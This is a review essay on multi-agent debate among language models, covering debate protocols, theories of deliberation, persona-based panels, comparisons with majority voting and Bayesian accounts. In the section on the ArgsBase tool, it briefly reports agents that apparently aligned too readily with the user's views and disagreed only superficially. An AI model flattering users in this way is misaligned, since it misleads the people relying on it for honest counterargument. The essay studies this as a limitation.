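# Whether debate among language-model agents is sustained deliberation or only shallow persuasion

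## How multi-agent debate works, and what deliberation would require

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. It began in 2023 as a way to get more accurate answers to mathematical and factual questions. Researchers have since used it for questions without a right answer, such as the topics that citizen assemblies discuss. The transcripts look much like deliberation in that agents cite one another, concede points, change their answers and often end in agreement. Researchers disagree about what causes this behavior. The agents may be responding to the reasons, to majorities and confident wording, or to their own earlier text. In some experiments, they hardly change their answers at all.

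A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In multi-agent debate, an agent is one instance of such a model, with its own prompt (the text it receives) and its own turns in the discussion. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies of the technique, cites a more demanding definition, in which an agent also plans, remembers and uses tools. The agents in the basic debate experiments are simpler. They have access to a peer's argument, or to their own earlier view, only if the controlling program pastes it into their prompt. The underlying model does not change during the debate.

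A persona prompt instructs an agent to speak for a particular person, role or viewpoint, such as a doctor or a mathematician. A round is one pass in which every agent answers once. An agent's stance is the answer or position it reports at a given moment.

### The standard protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the design that many later experiments copy. Each agent first answers the question alone. The program then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning, and asks it to use them as "additional information" and answer again. This step can be repeated for any number of rounds. Du, Li and colleagues mostly ran three agents, all copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, for two rounds.

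Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the cycle out formally. Let $q$ be the question, $g_i^{t-1}$ agent $i$'s own previous response, and $o_i^t$ the previous responses of all the others. The agent's new response is then a random draw from its model $l_i$:

$$g_i^t \sim l_i(P(q, o_i^t, g_i^{t-1}))$$

Here $P$ is the debate prompt, which joins the three pieces of text. After the last round, a majority vote over the agents' answers decides the group's answer.

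Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an arithmetic problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One agent answers 595 immediately. The other sets up the wrong equation, tries some numbers and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepts that there are 140 rubies but repeats part of its mistake by subtracting 35 from the emeralds, and answers 560. After one more exchange, it answers 595. The agent seems to have worked through its peer's argument to reach 560, since neither had proposed that number before. The change to 595 is harder to interpret because the sentences in which the agent accepts that answer repeat, word for word, what its peer wrote a round earlier. It may have redone the sum or simply copied.

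How readily an agent changes its answer also depends partly on the wording of its prompt. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and found that prompts encouraging agents to be stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. When two studies report different rates of changed answers, differences in their prompts may be part of the reason.

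Motger and colleagues found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers expect consensus at the end, some do not, and some add a judge. In most of the systems they reviewed, however, every agent sees every other agent's text verbatim, memory is short, and a vote decides the outcome. They attribute this similarity to convention, since few researchers have compared the alternatives systematically.

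### Debate before a judge

"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents whose only goal is to win see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

In their example of choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought about passports beforehand, because each side has a motive to bring up whatever the other left out. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant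 that penalising such a switch is unnatural compared with human discussion, in which both sides learn. They accept it because their hope rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

Judged debate aims to help the judge find the truth, and a debater that never changes its position is performing its role correctly. Peer debate has no outside judge, and it can improve the group's answer only if agents revise their own answers. A model's skill at persuading a judge is therefore poor evidence about whether it would accept a good point from a peer.

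### Deliberation, persuasion and conformity

Political theorists have argued for decades over what deliberation means. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define it minimally as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in a matter of common concern. This definition covers bad deliberation as well as good. They contrast deliberation with aggregation, the counting of votes, although established democracies use both, as does the standard debate protocol, in which agents talk and then vote. They also say that in good deliberation people change their minds because of good arguments and not bad ones, which is the criterion that matters most here.

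Simone Chambers's definition of deliberation, quoted by Politika, requires participants to be willing to revise their preferences in light of discussion, but they can meet this requirement without ever revising them. Xiromeriti (2025), in *What is Collective Deliberation?*, argues that participants must respond to one another's reasons but need not accept them. Agreement doesn't show that people share reasons. For example, a company board may unanimously raise wages, with one member expecting higher productivity and another acting on socialist ideals. A group can also reach agreement by dropping awkward evidence, so *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracks after every round how many of the facts initially given to the agents still appear in what they write. Changes of opinion aren't reliable evidence of deliberation either. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*,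 point out that non-deliberative mechanisms also produce them, including those behind group polarization, in which like-minded people move towards more extreme positions.

Together, these conditions define deliberation as an exchange of reasons among participants with differing views, in which views change or hold because of those reasons. Persuasion is broader and means changing another's stance through communication, whatever the quality of the reasons. Conformity means adopting a stance because others hold it, not because of their reasons. It can still lead to the right answer if the others are right.

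On these definitions, deliberation includes persuasion by reasons. An agent that drops a wrong sum because a peer pointed out the error has been persuaded, which is what deliberation should achieve. An eloquent exchange can also count as deliberation, since Bächtiger and colleagues describe how theorists widened "reasons" to "relevant considerations" and made room for testimony, storytelling and rhetoric. Persuasion is therefore "shallow" only if the number of peers, their confidence or their wording changes an agent's answer regardless of the merits of the case, or if the change does not last. An agent might, for example, return to its old answer once the peers' text has left its prompt.

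Most of the experiments don't use the kind of question this theory is about. Xiromeriti reserves deliberation for questions that no clear, objective method can settle, which excludes questions such as when a train arrives or how many gems are in a chest. Experimenters like questions with an answer key because the key lets them tell a correction from a new mistake. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, sees no principled reason to expect success on checkable tasks to carry over to disputes about values. That caution seems right, but failure on multiple-choice questions need not carry over either.

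### Why an agent might switch from A to B

Suppose three agents answer a multiple-choice question. One picks A, while the other two pick B and explain why. After one round, the first agent switches to B and writes a paragraph endorsing its peers' reasoning. That paragraph is weak evidence of why it switched. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning of their own. In three small open models, the forced answer already matched the eventual new answer in 49 to 65 percent of switches. Finding the cause of a switch requires rerunning the same turn with one thing changed.

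An agent that changes its answer during a debate may not have been influenced by its peers. Its answers are sampled at random, so a second attempt can differ from the first, and a request to reconsider may itself hint that the first answer was wrong. If the agent would have switched to the same answer anyway, it has neither deliberated nor conformed. A no-peer control tests for this by giving the same agent the same question, its first answer and the same invitation to reconsider, but not the other agents' responses. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this control with GPT-4o agents on questions where the agents had disagreed, and 37 percent of the answers changed.

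If the agent keeps answer A in that control, the experimenter can show it that both peers chose B, without showing their reasons. Hao and colleagues use "strict conformity" for cases where an agent that is stable on its own adopts a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. The term describes the agent's behaviour and leaves its motive open. Switching can be reasonable, because two votes for B are some evidence for B. That evidence is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. To separate the effect of the number of peers from the effect of their confidence, the experimenter keeps the arguments fixed and changes either how many peers back B or how sure they sound.

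Researchers can test whether an agent responds to a peer's reasons by comparing its response to bare answers with its response to answers plus reasons. If it stays at A after seeing two votes for B but switches once it sees the argument, it has responded to something in the argument's text, which could be just its length or its resemblance to reasoning. A stricter comparison therefore replaces the argument with filler of equal length, or with a bad argument for the same answer. An agent that switches only for the good argument is doing what Bächtiger and colleagues ask of deliberators. If it switches just as readily for the bad one, it is reacting to the presence of an argument rather than its merits.

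The agent's own earlier response can also affect its answer, because the standard protocol includes it in the prompt beside the peers' messages. This text would usually be expected to keep the agent at A. But if it conceded a point in favour of B, or contained a line of working that leads there, the agent may switch because of that text rather than anything its peers wrote. Once the agent has written B, that response enters the next prompt and may help keep it at B, so apparent conviction may partly result from the agent rereading its own answer. An experimenter can test for this influence by deleting the earlier response or changing its label. Batra and colleagues swapped labels so that identical words appeared once as the agent's own opinion and once as a peer's, and all three models tended to favour the text labelled as their own.

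These causes can combine, as when a reason persuades an agent that two opposing votes had already made less likely to keep its answer. Answers also vary between runs on the same question, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of what caused a particular switch. The comparisons give a switching rate over many questions, for a particular model and prompt.

### When nobody moves

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) gave 50 opinion questions on politics and society to groups of two or three agents, built from GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Hostile instructions made the agents report far less agreement with one another. Yet across all the groups, an agent's final choice matched its first in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons.

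An agent that keeps its answer may have considered the objection and have a reply to it, or it may be showing inertia, meaning it would have repeated itself whatever the others wrote. Counting changed answers can't distinguish the two, because both score zero. Better evidence would be whether the agent addresses the particular objection, whether a stronger argument or a new fact would change its answer, and whether anything short of the final answer changes. Qian tested the last of these in the two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, by comparing the effect of a peer's argument with that of neutral filler. After an exchange of disagreement, agents endorsed their own earlier statements less strongly if they had read the argument, and the effect was larger in Qwen3.8-27B. This is evidence against pure inertia, at least in those models.

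Du and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their agents were very hard to talk out of a fact when many copies of the model had independently given the same answer. This firmness may come from knowledge or, equally, from a stock answer that the model produces under any pressure. Only a case in which the stock answer is wrong would distinguish the two.

### Three views of the evidence

One view is that agents exchange reasons and gain from it. Du and colleagues report cases in which every agent starts with a wrong answer and the group still reaches the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced. Another view is that debate is mostly voting with added pressure to agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the reported gains to majority voting and finds that further rounds do not raise the agents' expected accuracy. Flechtner defends a third view, that agents talk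 respectfully and justify their claims well but do not reliably reach meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the choices. People can reach meta-consensus while still disagreeing about what to do.

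## Debate and deliberation systems built on personas

Designers give debating agents personas for several purposes. Some want a better answer and hope that agents with different roles will catch different mistakes. Others want each agent to represent a person or group, such as a voter or a political party. In some experiments, the persona consists of beliefs that the experimenter can strengthen or weaken. In a few tools, a person joins the discussion and the agents help that person think. The purpose largely determines what the designers measure. A panel built to grade answers can grade them well even if no agent responds to another's reasons.

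### Roles meant to improve an answer

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) addressed a weakness of self-reflection, in which a single model criticises and revises its own answer. Once the model had settled on an answer, it rarely produced a new idea, even if the answer was wrong. They therefore gave it an opponent. An affirmative debater answers first, and a negative debater, whose prompt includes the words "You disagree with the affirmative side's points", gives its own reasons and answer. Both see the whole debate so far. After each round, a language model acting as judge decides whether the correct solution has emerged. If it hasn't after three rounds, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

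In one debate, the task is to find the average speed of a walker who climbs a hill at 1 metre per second and comes down at 3 metres per second. The affirmative debater averages the two numbers and answers 2. The negative debater objects that the answer depends on the length of the hill. This is false, because the length cancels out, but the objection leads the debaters to consider distance and time, and the negative debater reaches the correct answer, 1.5. The disagreement was useful here, but it does not show how the model judged the first answer, because its prompt required it to disagree with whatever it read.

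On 200 trick questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26 percent right alone, 27.5 percent with self-reflection and 37 percent with debate. GPT-4 alone got 51 percent. On a translation task, Liang and colleagues found that some disagreement helped, but telling the agents to disagree on every point did not give the best results. Adding a third and fourth debater made the translations worse. With more text to read, the agents tended to forget one another's views, which is a more serious problem for deliberation than for translation.

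Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested the same design with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. On average, the final answer was less accurate than the first debater's opening answer. They attribute the drop to the negative debater, which has to contradict correct answers too. The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues chose tasks on which the obvious answer is usually wrong, where compulsory disagreement should help most. Smit and colleagues also found that changing how much the agents were told to agree could raise accuracy considerably.

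*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a panel of agents to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Each agent's prompt contains the question, both answers, the criteria, the discussion so far and a role description. Under one description, which begins "You are Psychologist, one of the referees in this task", the agent is to study human behaviour and mental processes and help the others choose the better response.

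This persona prompt specifies a name, a field and a duty, but not what a psychologist would value in an answer, which answer to prefer, or how good a reason the agent needs to change sides. The model fills these gaps from its training, and another model may fill them differently. The Critic role has more instructions on how to behave, since it has to question the other referees' judgments.

By default, two agents speak in turn for two rounds, each reading what earlier speakers wrote. The prompt does not require consensus. The final result is the majority vote, or the average if the agents give scores. Chan and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on 80 questions with those of human annotators. Agreement rose from 53.8 percent for a single ChatGPT agent to 60 percent for the panel, a gain of five verdicts, and from 61.3 to 63.8 percent with GPT-4, a gain of two.

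When both ChatGPT agents had the same role description, the gain disappeared. Chan and colleagues conclude that diverse roles are essential. Agents with different roles may offer each other better reasons, or they may just make different mistakes, which a vote can partly cancel out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test a panel with diverse roles that votes without discussion.

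Chan and colleagues also print an exchange about two answers on coping with stress. Alice prefers the second answer because it has more detail. Bob points out that the first is more concise, and Carol calls them equally valuable. A turn later Alice still leans towards the second answer, but the panel finally calls a tie, as the human annotators had. Chan and colleagues interpret this as mutual understanding and compromise. They may be right, since Bob's point about brevity is a relevant reason. But much of the later discussion restates the trade-off between brevity and detail, and models that tend to find merit on both sides could reach the same result.

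### Personas that stand for citizens and parties

A persona needs more detail than a job title to represent a person. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a software library, draws a real respondent from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and turns that person's demographic traits and political stances into a prompt. Separate "combination instructions" set how the agent uses other agents' answers, for example by giving weight to rational arguments or to emotional ones. The user chooses whether agents work alone, pass answers down a chain, debate in pairs or form a network in which some agents' answers reach more of the others. The user also sets the number of cycles and can add a moderator that summarises the results.

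Ashkinaze and colleagues asked members of the intended audience to judge the output. In 88 percent of trials, conservatives preferred a simulated conservative focus group's ideas for solar-panel companies to those of a single model. In 69 percent of trials about charter schools and 66 percent of those about homeless shelters, liberals preferred ideas from simulated liberals to those of a single model told to reason step by step.

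The 88 percent result came from a set-up in which each agent answered alone, without reading the others' ideas, and a moderator combined the answers. It shows that simulated citizens can please a real audience without deliberating. It doesn't show that conversation does harm, because the topics and baselines differ.

Instructions also shape the style of a discussion. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed one line of the instructions so that agents argued either rationally or emotionally about ballot measures, and crowdworkers identified which instruction the agents had been given with 89 percent accuracy. Personal testimony in such a transcript may therefore appear because the designer asked for it. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their system as inspired by human deliberation, not as a substitute for it. *AGORA* (2026) has agents with stakeholder roles propose, criticise, vote on and revise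 transit plans. Its stated aim is similarly limited to controlled sensitivity analysis, not realistic behaviour.

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) doubt that a prompt alone can keep an agent partisan. They argue that training on human feedback makes models neutral and agreeable, which a party negotiator should not be. So they trained three versions of Gemma 3 27B, each on the 2019 manifesto of a different Flemish party. The training favoured answers in the party's voice over neutral answers and answers from an opposing ideology. Before each turn, the program also retrieves up to five relevant manifesto passages and adds them to the prompt as limits on what the party may concede.

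The parties negotiate through a formateur, the Belgian term for the politician who leads coalition talks. This agent runs on the largest party's model but is prompted to act as a neutral broker. It drafts an agreement, revises it over four rounds and judges whether the result is a balanced consensus. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the talks three times on 22 policy areas, then used another model to trace each provision back to the manifestos. About 44 percent of the provisions kept the manifesto material intact, 14 percent weakened it, and another 14 percent combined material from different manifesto passages. But 22 percent, including an invented target for education spending, had no basis in the manifestos or the opening statements.

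The weakened and combined provisions look like the results of compromise. But the tracing only compares manifestos and opening statements with the final text. It doesn't analyse the transcript in between, so it can't establish why a party conceded. Van Mulders and colleagues also compared the provisions with the real 2019 coalition agreement. About 10 percent had a full counterpart there and 36 percent had a partial one. This is weak evidence of realistic negotiation, because the real parties had campaigned on the same manifestos, and a program that merely merged them might also have matched part of the agreement.

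The design also limits what we can learn about deliberation from these agents. Deliberators must be willing to revise their preferences, and both the training and the prompts discourage these agents from doing so. That makes sense for coalition bargaining, in which negotiators answer to their parties. It is less clear whether the extra training was necessary, because Van Mulders and colleagues leave the comparison with prompt-only agents to future work.

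In *CHORUS*, Koursaris, Domalis and colleagues (2026) set out to generate realistic discussions for testing software that analyses online consultations. Ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed extreme weather for 20 simulated minutes. Four played casual users, three advocates, two sceptics and one an expert. Each persona sets a biography, core beliefs, a tone and a typical message length, from 10–20 words for casual users up to 100 for the expert. The expert and sceptics see the full discussion, while the others see only the most recent part.

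Koursaris and colleagues use random draws to decide when each agent posts and whether it replies to someone or starts a new comment, because they worried that a model left to choose would follow its own habits instead of a real user's. The number of replies therefore doesn't show whether the agents found one another's points worth answering. The expert agent replied to nobody, even though each of its posts was set to have a 60 percent chance of being a reply. The discussion stops when time runs out, and the agents have no decision to reach.

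Thirty people involved in the consultation platform's project rated the synthetic discussions 4.6 out of 5 for realism, 4.1 for coherence and 4.3 for usefulness to the platform's software. The questionnaire stated that the content was synthetic, and Koursaris and colleagues have not yet compared it with real discussions. The ratings suggest that the posts sound plausible, but they don't measure whether any agent changed its view or why.

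### Agents with a set degree of open-mindedness

ChatEval's psychologist has no instruction about how easily to give way. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, made this an explicit setting. Each agent's prompt includes a "belief box", a list of statements with a strength from 1 to 5, and a level of open-mindedness, also from 1 to 5. Their model of belief change is simple:

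$$v' = \lambda a + v$$

Here $v$ is the strength of a belief before an argument, $v'$ is its strength afterwards, $a$ is the force of the argument, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's open-mindedness. In the debates, the language model reads the discussion and reports a new strength. The equation is supposed to describe this new strength, but no program computes the sum.

Bilgin and colleagues gave agents a position on a case in professional ethics and a level of open-mindedness, then showed them a counter-argument and asked whether they changed their stance. The lowest level tells the agent to dismiss opposing arguments without consideration, and the highest reads, "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance." Higher levels produced more changes in Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Since the highest level tells the agent to change its stance, this result mostly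 measures how well the models follow instructions.

Each case came with a winning and a losing argument from an argumentation game. Agents set to be more open-minded switched more readily from the losing side to the winning one, but also from the winning side to the losing one. The setting lowered their resistance to good and bad arguments alike, whereas an open-minded person should become easier to persuade with good arguments in particular.

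Bilgin and colleagues then put one agent in a four-round debate against up to four opponents, with the whole conversation visible. They gave every agent the highest open-mindedness and belief strength. These instructions conflict, because agents at belief strength 5 are instructed to defend their view firmly and passionately. Against four opponents in the ethics cases, Phi-4 agents changed their belief 47 percent of the time, Llama 3.3 agents 8 percent and GPT-4o-mini agents less than 1 percent. The models may differ in how they respond to arguments, or only in which of the two instructions they follow.

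A larger opposition did not always have more influence. On multiple-choice exam questions where the lone agent started with the correct answer, all three models changed their answer less often against three opponents than against one. Llama 3.3 changed its answer 18.4 percent of the time against one opponent and 15 percent against three, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Belief boxes have one advantage over a final vote because they record a number after each round, which can show an agent gradually losing confidence before it changes sides. Bilgin and colleagues report that agents often held firm in the early rounds, then lowered their reported strength to 1 or 2 before switching. That number is still text generated by the model, so it needs the same controls as any other stated reason or stance.

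### When a person joins the discussion

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a tool in which a person chooses a topic and deliberates with two models, Command R and Llama 3.3 70B. A third model moderates. A fourth stays out of the conversation and fills a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments. No participant speaks twice in a row, and the person gets at least one of every three turns. The discussion has no fixed end, and some testers asked for a button to finish it.

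The deliberators' prompts set rules of conduct but assign no identity or viewpoint. Llama, for example, has instructions to choose one task per turn: propose something, argue for it, answer criticism or work towards a shared position. It also has to keep to 150 words and balance conviction with openness to refinement. The prompt leaves Llama to choose its position and whether to disagree with the person at all.

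Turkstra and colleagues asked 12 people to try the tool. All agreed that it helped them consider multiple perspectives, but one noticed that the agents sometimes seemed too aligned with the user's views. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may try to please the user or disagree only superficially. When someone made a fallacious argument, the agents tended to change the subject or stress a more relevant claim, despite instructions to flag the fallacy.

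A tool like this could work even if its agents never respond to reasons, because they can still raise objections that the person had missed. The objections have to be real, however, not just superficial disagreement. The questionnaire measured how helpful people found the tool. Testing whether it improved their reasoning would require a comparison, such as with a single chatbot, which Turkstra and colleagues recommend.

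### Short discussions and visible transcripts

| System | What the designer sets | Agents and length | What agents see | How it ends | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Side to argue | 2 debaters, 1 judge; up to 3 rounds | Whole debate | Judge stops it or extracts an answer | Accuracy, translation quality |
| ChatEval | Job or viewpoint | 2 by default; 2 rounds | Earlier speakers' messages | Vote or average | Match with human ratings |
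| Plurals | Survey respondent's traits and views | User decides | User decides | Set cycles, optional summary | Real audiences' preferences |
| Digital Pantheon | Party, through training and manifesto | 3 parties, 1 formateur; 4 rounds | State of talks, own manifesto | Final draft | Origin of provisions, match with history |
| CHORUS | Biography, beliefs, tone, length | 10; 20 simulated minutes | Recent or full discussion | Time runs out | Expert ratings |
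| Belief boxes | Beliefs, strength, open-mindedness | 2 to 5; 4 rounds | Whole debate | Fixed number of rounds | Belief change |
| ArgsBase | Conduct, no viewpoint | 2 deliberators, 1 moderator, 1 person | Conversation so far | No fixed end | User questionnaire |

The systems with a fixed number of rounds never run more than four. Chan and colleagues found no clear gain from more rounds, and in Digital Pantheon's trial runs the parties had little new to add after the fourth. These are good reasons to stop if the aim is an answer or a draft agreement, but a discussion this short can't show whether a change of view lasts.

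Most of the systems also put all or much of the earlier discussion back into the prompt, so an agent that recalls a peer's objection two rounds later may be rereading it. Choices like these make the systems hard to compare. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate system and warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't report these decisions. Persona wording adds to that problem, as the conflicting instructions in the belief-box experiment show.

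These systems are evaluated on accuracy, agreement or realism, depending on their purpose, but they can do well on any of these without deliberation. A vote can raise accuracy by cancelling out errors, agents can agree because they were instructed to be agreeable, and agents in a realistic discussion may not influence one another at all. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that simulated Korean citizens argued, replied to one another and often changed position, but their positions changed similarly when they could not see what the others had written.

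## The case that agents exchange reasons and gain from it

Copies of one model often give different answers to the same question. The original argument for multi-agent debate is that if one copy makes a mistake that the others avoid, they can point it out or show the correct working.

Early results from Du and colleagues fitted this account. On arithmetic problems, a single gpt-3.5-turbo agent was right 67 percent of the time, a majority vote of three agents 69 percent, and three agents after two rounds of debate 82 percent. A vote only counts answers, so the extra 13 points seemed to come from the exchange. On school mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 77, 81 and 85 percent. When agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to leave out facts they disagreed on, and accuracy rose from 66 to 74 percent.

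However, debate used more computation than voting in this comparison. Three agents produce three responses for a vote but six over two rounds of debate, and in debate they also have to read one another's text. Some of the gain could come from this extra computation.

### Voting with the same budget

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave both methods the same number of responses. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine, so the rival method was a majority vote among nine independent responses from the same model. They tested 23 open models, most of them small, on 100 problems per task. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

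| Task | One response | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate and voting both clearly beat a single response on the last three tasks, and voting beats debate on common-sense questions. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), mostly because agents reread one another's responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) likewise found in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate among small models used two to three times as many tokens as having each agent correct itself alone, and was no more accurate.

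Experimenters may underrate debate if they don't check whether transcripts have grown too long for the models to read in full. This happened without any warning in the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues, and debate looked 1.8 points worse than voting. Fixing the problem brought the two level.

Debate can also correct answers that voting gets wrong, even when the two methods have equal average accuracy. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a two-agent debate with a vote among three responses, under the same cap on generated text, on 300 questions that require linking several facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate was right and the vote wrong on 47 questions, and the reverse happened on 37. In 17 of the 47 (36 percent), all three responses had agreed on the wrong answer, so counting the votes differently could not have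 helped. (The paper's abstract puts this share at 66 percent, but its detailed results give that figure only if partly split votes are included.) Debate also got 18 questions wrong that all three responses had answered correctly. Those who claim that agents gain from exchanging reasons therefore need to explain when corrections should outnumber new mistakes.

### Debate as inference about a hidden concept

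Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) offer such an explanation in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They assume that every response is based on a "concept", a way of understanding the question. In the earlier problem about a hill walker's average speed, one concept is to average the two speeds, and the correct one is to divide total distance by total time. Agents can't see which concepts their peers are using, but their peers' responses are evidence about which concept fits the question.

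In the model, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ a concept and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the responses from the last round. The agent's new belief in the concept is

$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Suppose that, after reading the question, an agent gives the distance-and-time concept a 30 percent chance of being right and simple averaging 70 percent. It then reads a peer's working, which is four times as likely if distance-and-time is right as it is if simple averaging is right. The odds change from 3:7 to 12:7, and the agent's belief in distance-and-time, the correct concept, rises to 63 percent. This change depends on the peer's written working as well as its answer.

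Hu and colleagues derive two theorems from this model. The first is that agents can expect to do better in the next round if at least one response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. The second is that, if the first round contains such a response, the final answer after debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the first answers.

The theorems assume that every question has one true concept, under which both the question and a right answer are more likely than under any other concept. They also assume that no agent rules any concept out completely and that, once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another and of the earlier discussion. Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and instances of the same model often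 do both.

Even within the model, one good response may not be enough. If the agent also reads responses from two peers who averaged the speeds, and each response is twice as likely under that concept, the odds become 12:28 and the agent is back at 30 percent. The proof of the first theorem works only if the other responses are equally favourable with and without the good one.

The proof of the second theorem has a more serious gap. It treats the first vote as roughly as accurate as the average agent, and claims that any difference becomes negligible in large groups. But if seven independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 71 percent of the time, and this advantage grows as more agents join. Debate has to beat the majority's accuracy, so the theorems are better understood as describing how a good response could spread than as guaranteeing that debate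 outperforms voting.

The experimental results are also mixed. Hu and colleagues had seven agents debate for up to ten rounds and compared them with a vote of seven, across six datasets and several models. Debate scored higher in 15 comparisons and lower in 6, with one tie. Gemini-2.0-Flash gained on all six datasets, by up to 4 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 8 points on questions about sport. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and a full-length debate used at least ten times as many responses as the vote. On one dataset, most groups were either entirely right or entirely wrong after two rounds, so the exchange could spread mistakes as well as corrections.

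*Debate or Vote* reaches the opposite conclusion from a different model, in which equal agents only count answers and their average belief in the right one stays the same. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that both can be right, because debate helps only when some agent has information that the others lack. In their system, one agent answers first and consults peers only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest uncertainty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash on 500 mathematics problems, this scored 87.2 percent, compared with 86.4 for a vote of seven and 74.8 for ordinary debate. The lead over voting is four problems, but the system used only about a fifth of the tokens.

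### Diverse answers and honest confidence

If debate helps only when a good response spreads among the agents, designers can try to make sure that one is present and that agents notice it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for each.

To make it more likely that a debate would start with a right answer, one study sampled ten candidate answers and began with a set of five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79 to 91 percent with Qwen-2.5-7B and from 74 to 90 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. The study also proves that this method improves debate on average, provided that having more distinct answers never lowers the chance of success.

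That condition matters because selecting for variety can make the right answer less common. If seven of the ten candidates are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selection leaves two right answers and three wrong ones, which cuts the right answer's share from 70 to 40 percent. Agents that only counted answers would then do worse. Yet this selection alone beat ordinary debate in 11 of 12 comparisons across the two models and six benchmarks, which suggests that agents can sometimes recognise a right answer when they read it. However, naturally occurring variety was only very weakly correlated with debate's gains (0.07 and 0.02).

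Persona prompts seem to be a poor source of useful variety, at least in smaller models. When Ferreira and colleagues gave three agents nearly identical personas, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points on the three harder tasks. The most varied sets of personas recovered only part of the loss.

The other method uses confidence. Each agent reports a number from 0 to 10 with its answer, and in the theoretical model its peers give more weight to confident answers. An agent's belief $p$ in the right answer then changes as follows:

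$$p_t = \lambda\,p_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,q$$

Here $q$ is the share of all reported confidence that supports the right answer, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent keeps on its old belief. If two agents give the right answer with confidence 9 each and three give wrong answers with confidence 4 each, the right answer is backed by 40 percent of the agents but gets 60 percent of the confidence. As long as agents tend to be more confident when they are right, $q$ is on average higher than the agents' current belief, and their beliefs drift towards the right answer.

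Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained the agents with rewards for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. With both methods combined, five agents debating for five rounds beat a vote of five in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Ordinary debate had lost to the vote in 9 of the 12. The trained debates used more computing than the vote. Training on right answers alone does not explain the gain, because agents trained without the confidence reward did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

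During training, the agents learned to give only a final answer and stopped engaging with one another's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". In these debates, such phrases are weak evidence that an agent considered its peers' reasons, because training rewarded the words themselves.

Following a peer's well-calibrated confidence score is sensible, but it isn't the same as weighing a reason, because the agent could improve its answer this way without understanding why the peer was right.

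### A logic puzzle with truth-tellers, liars and spies

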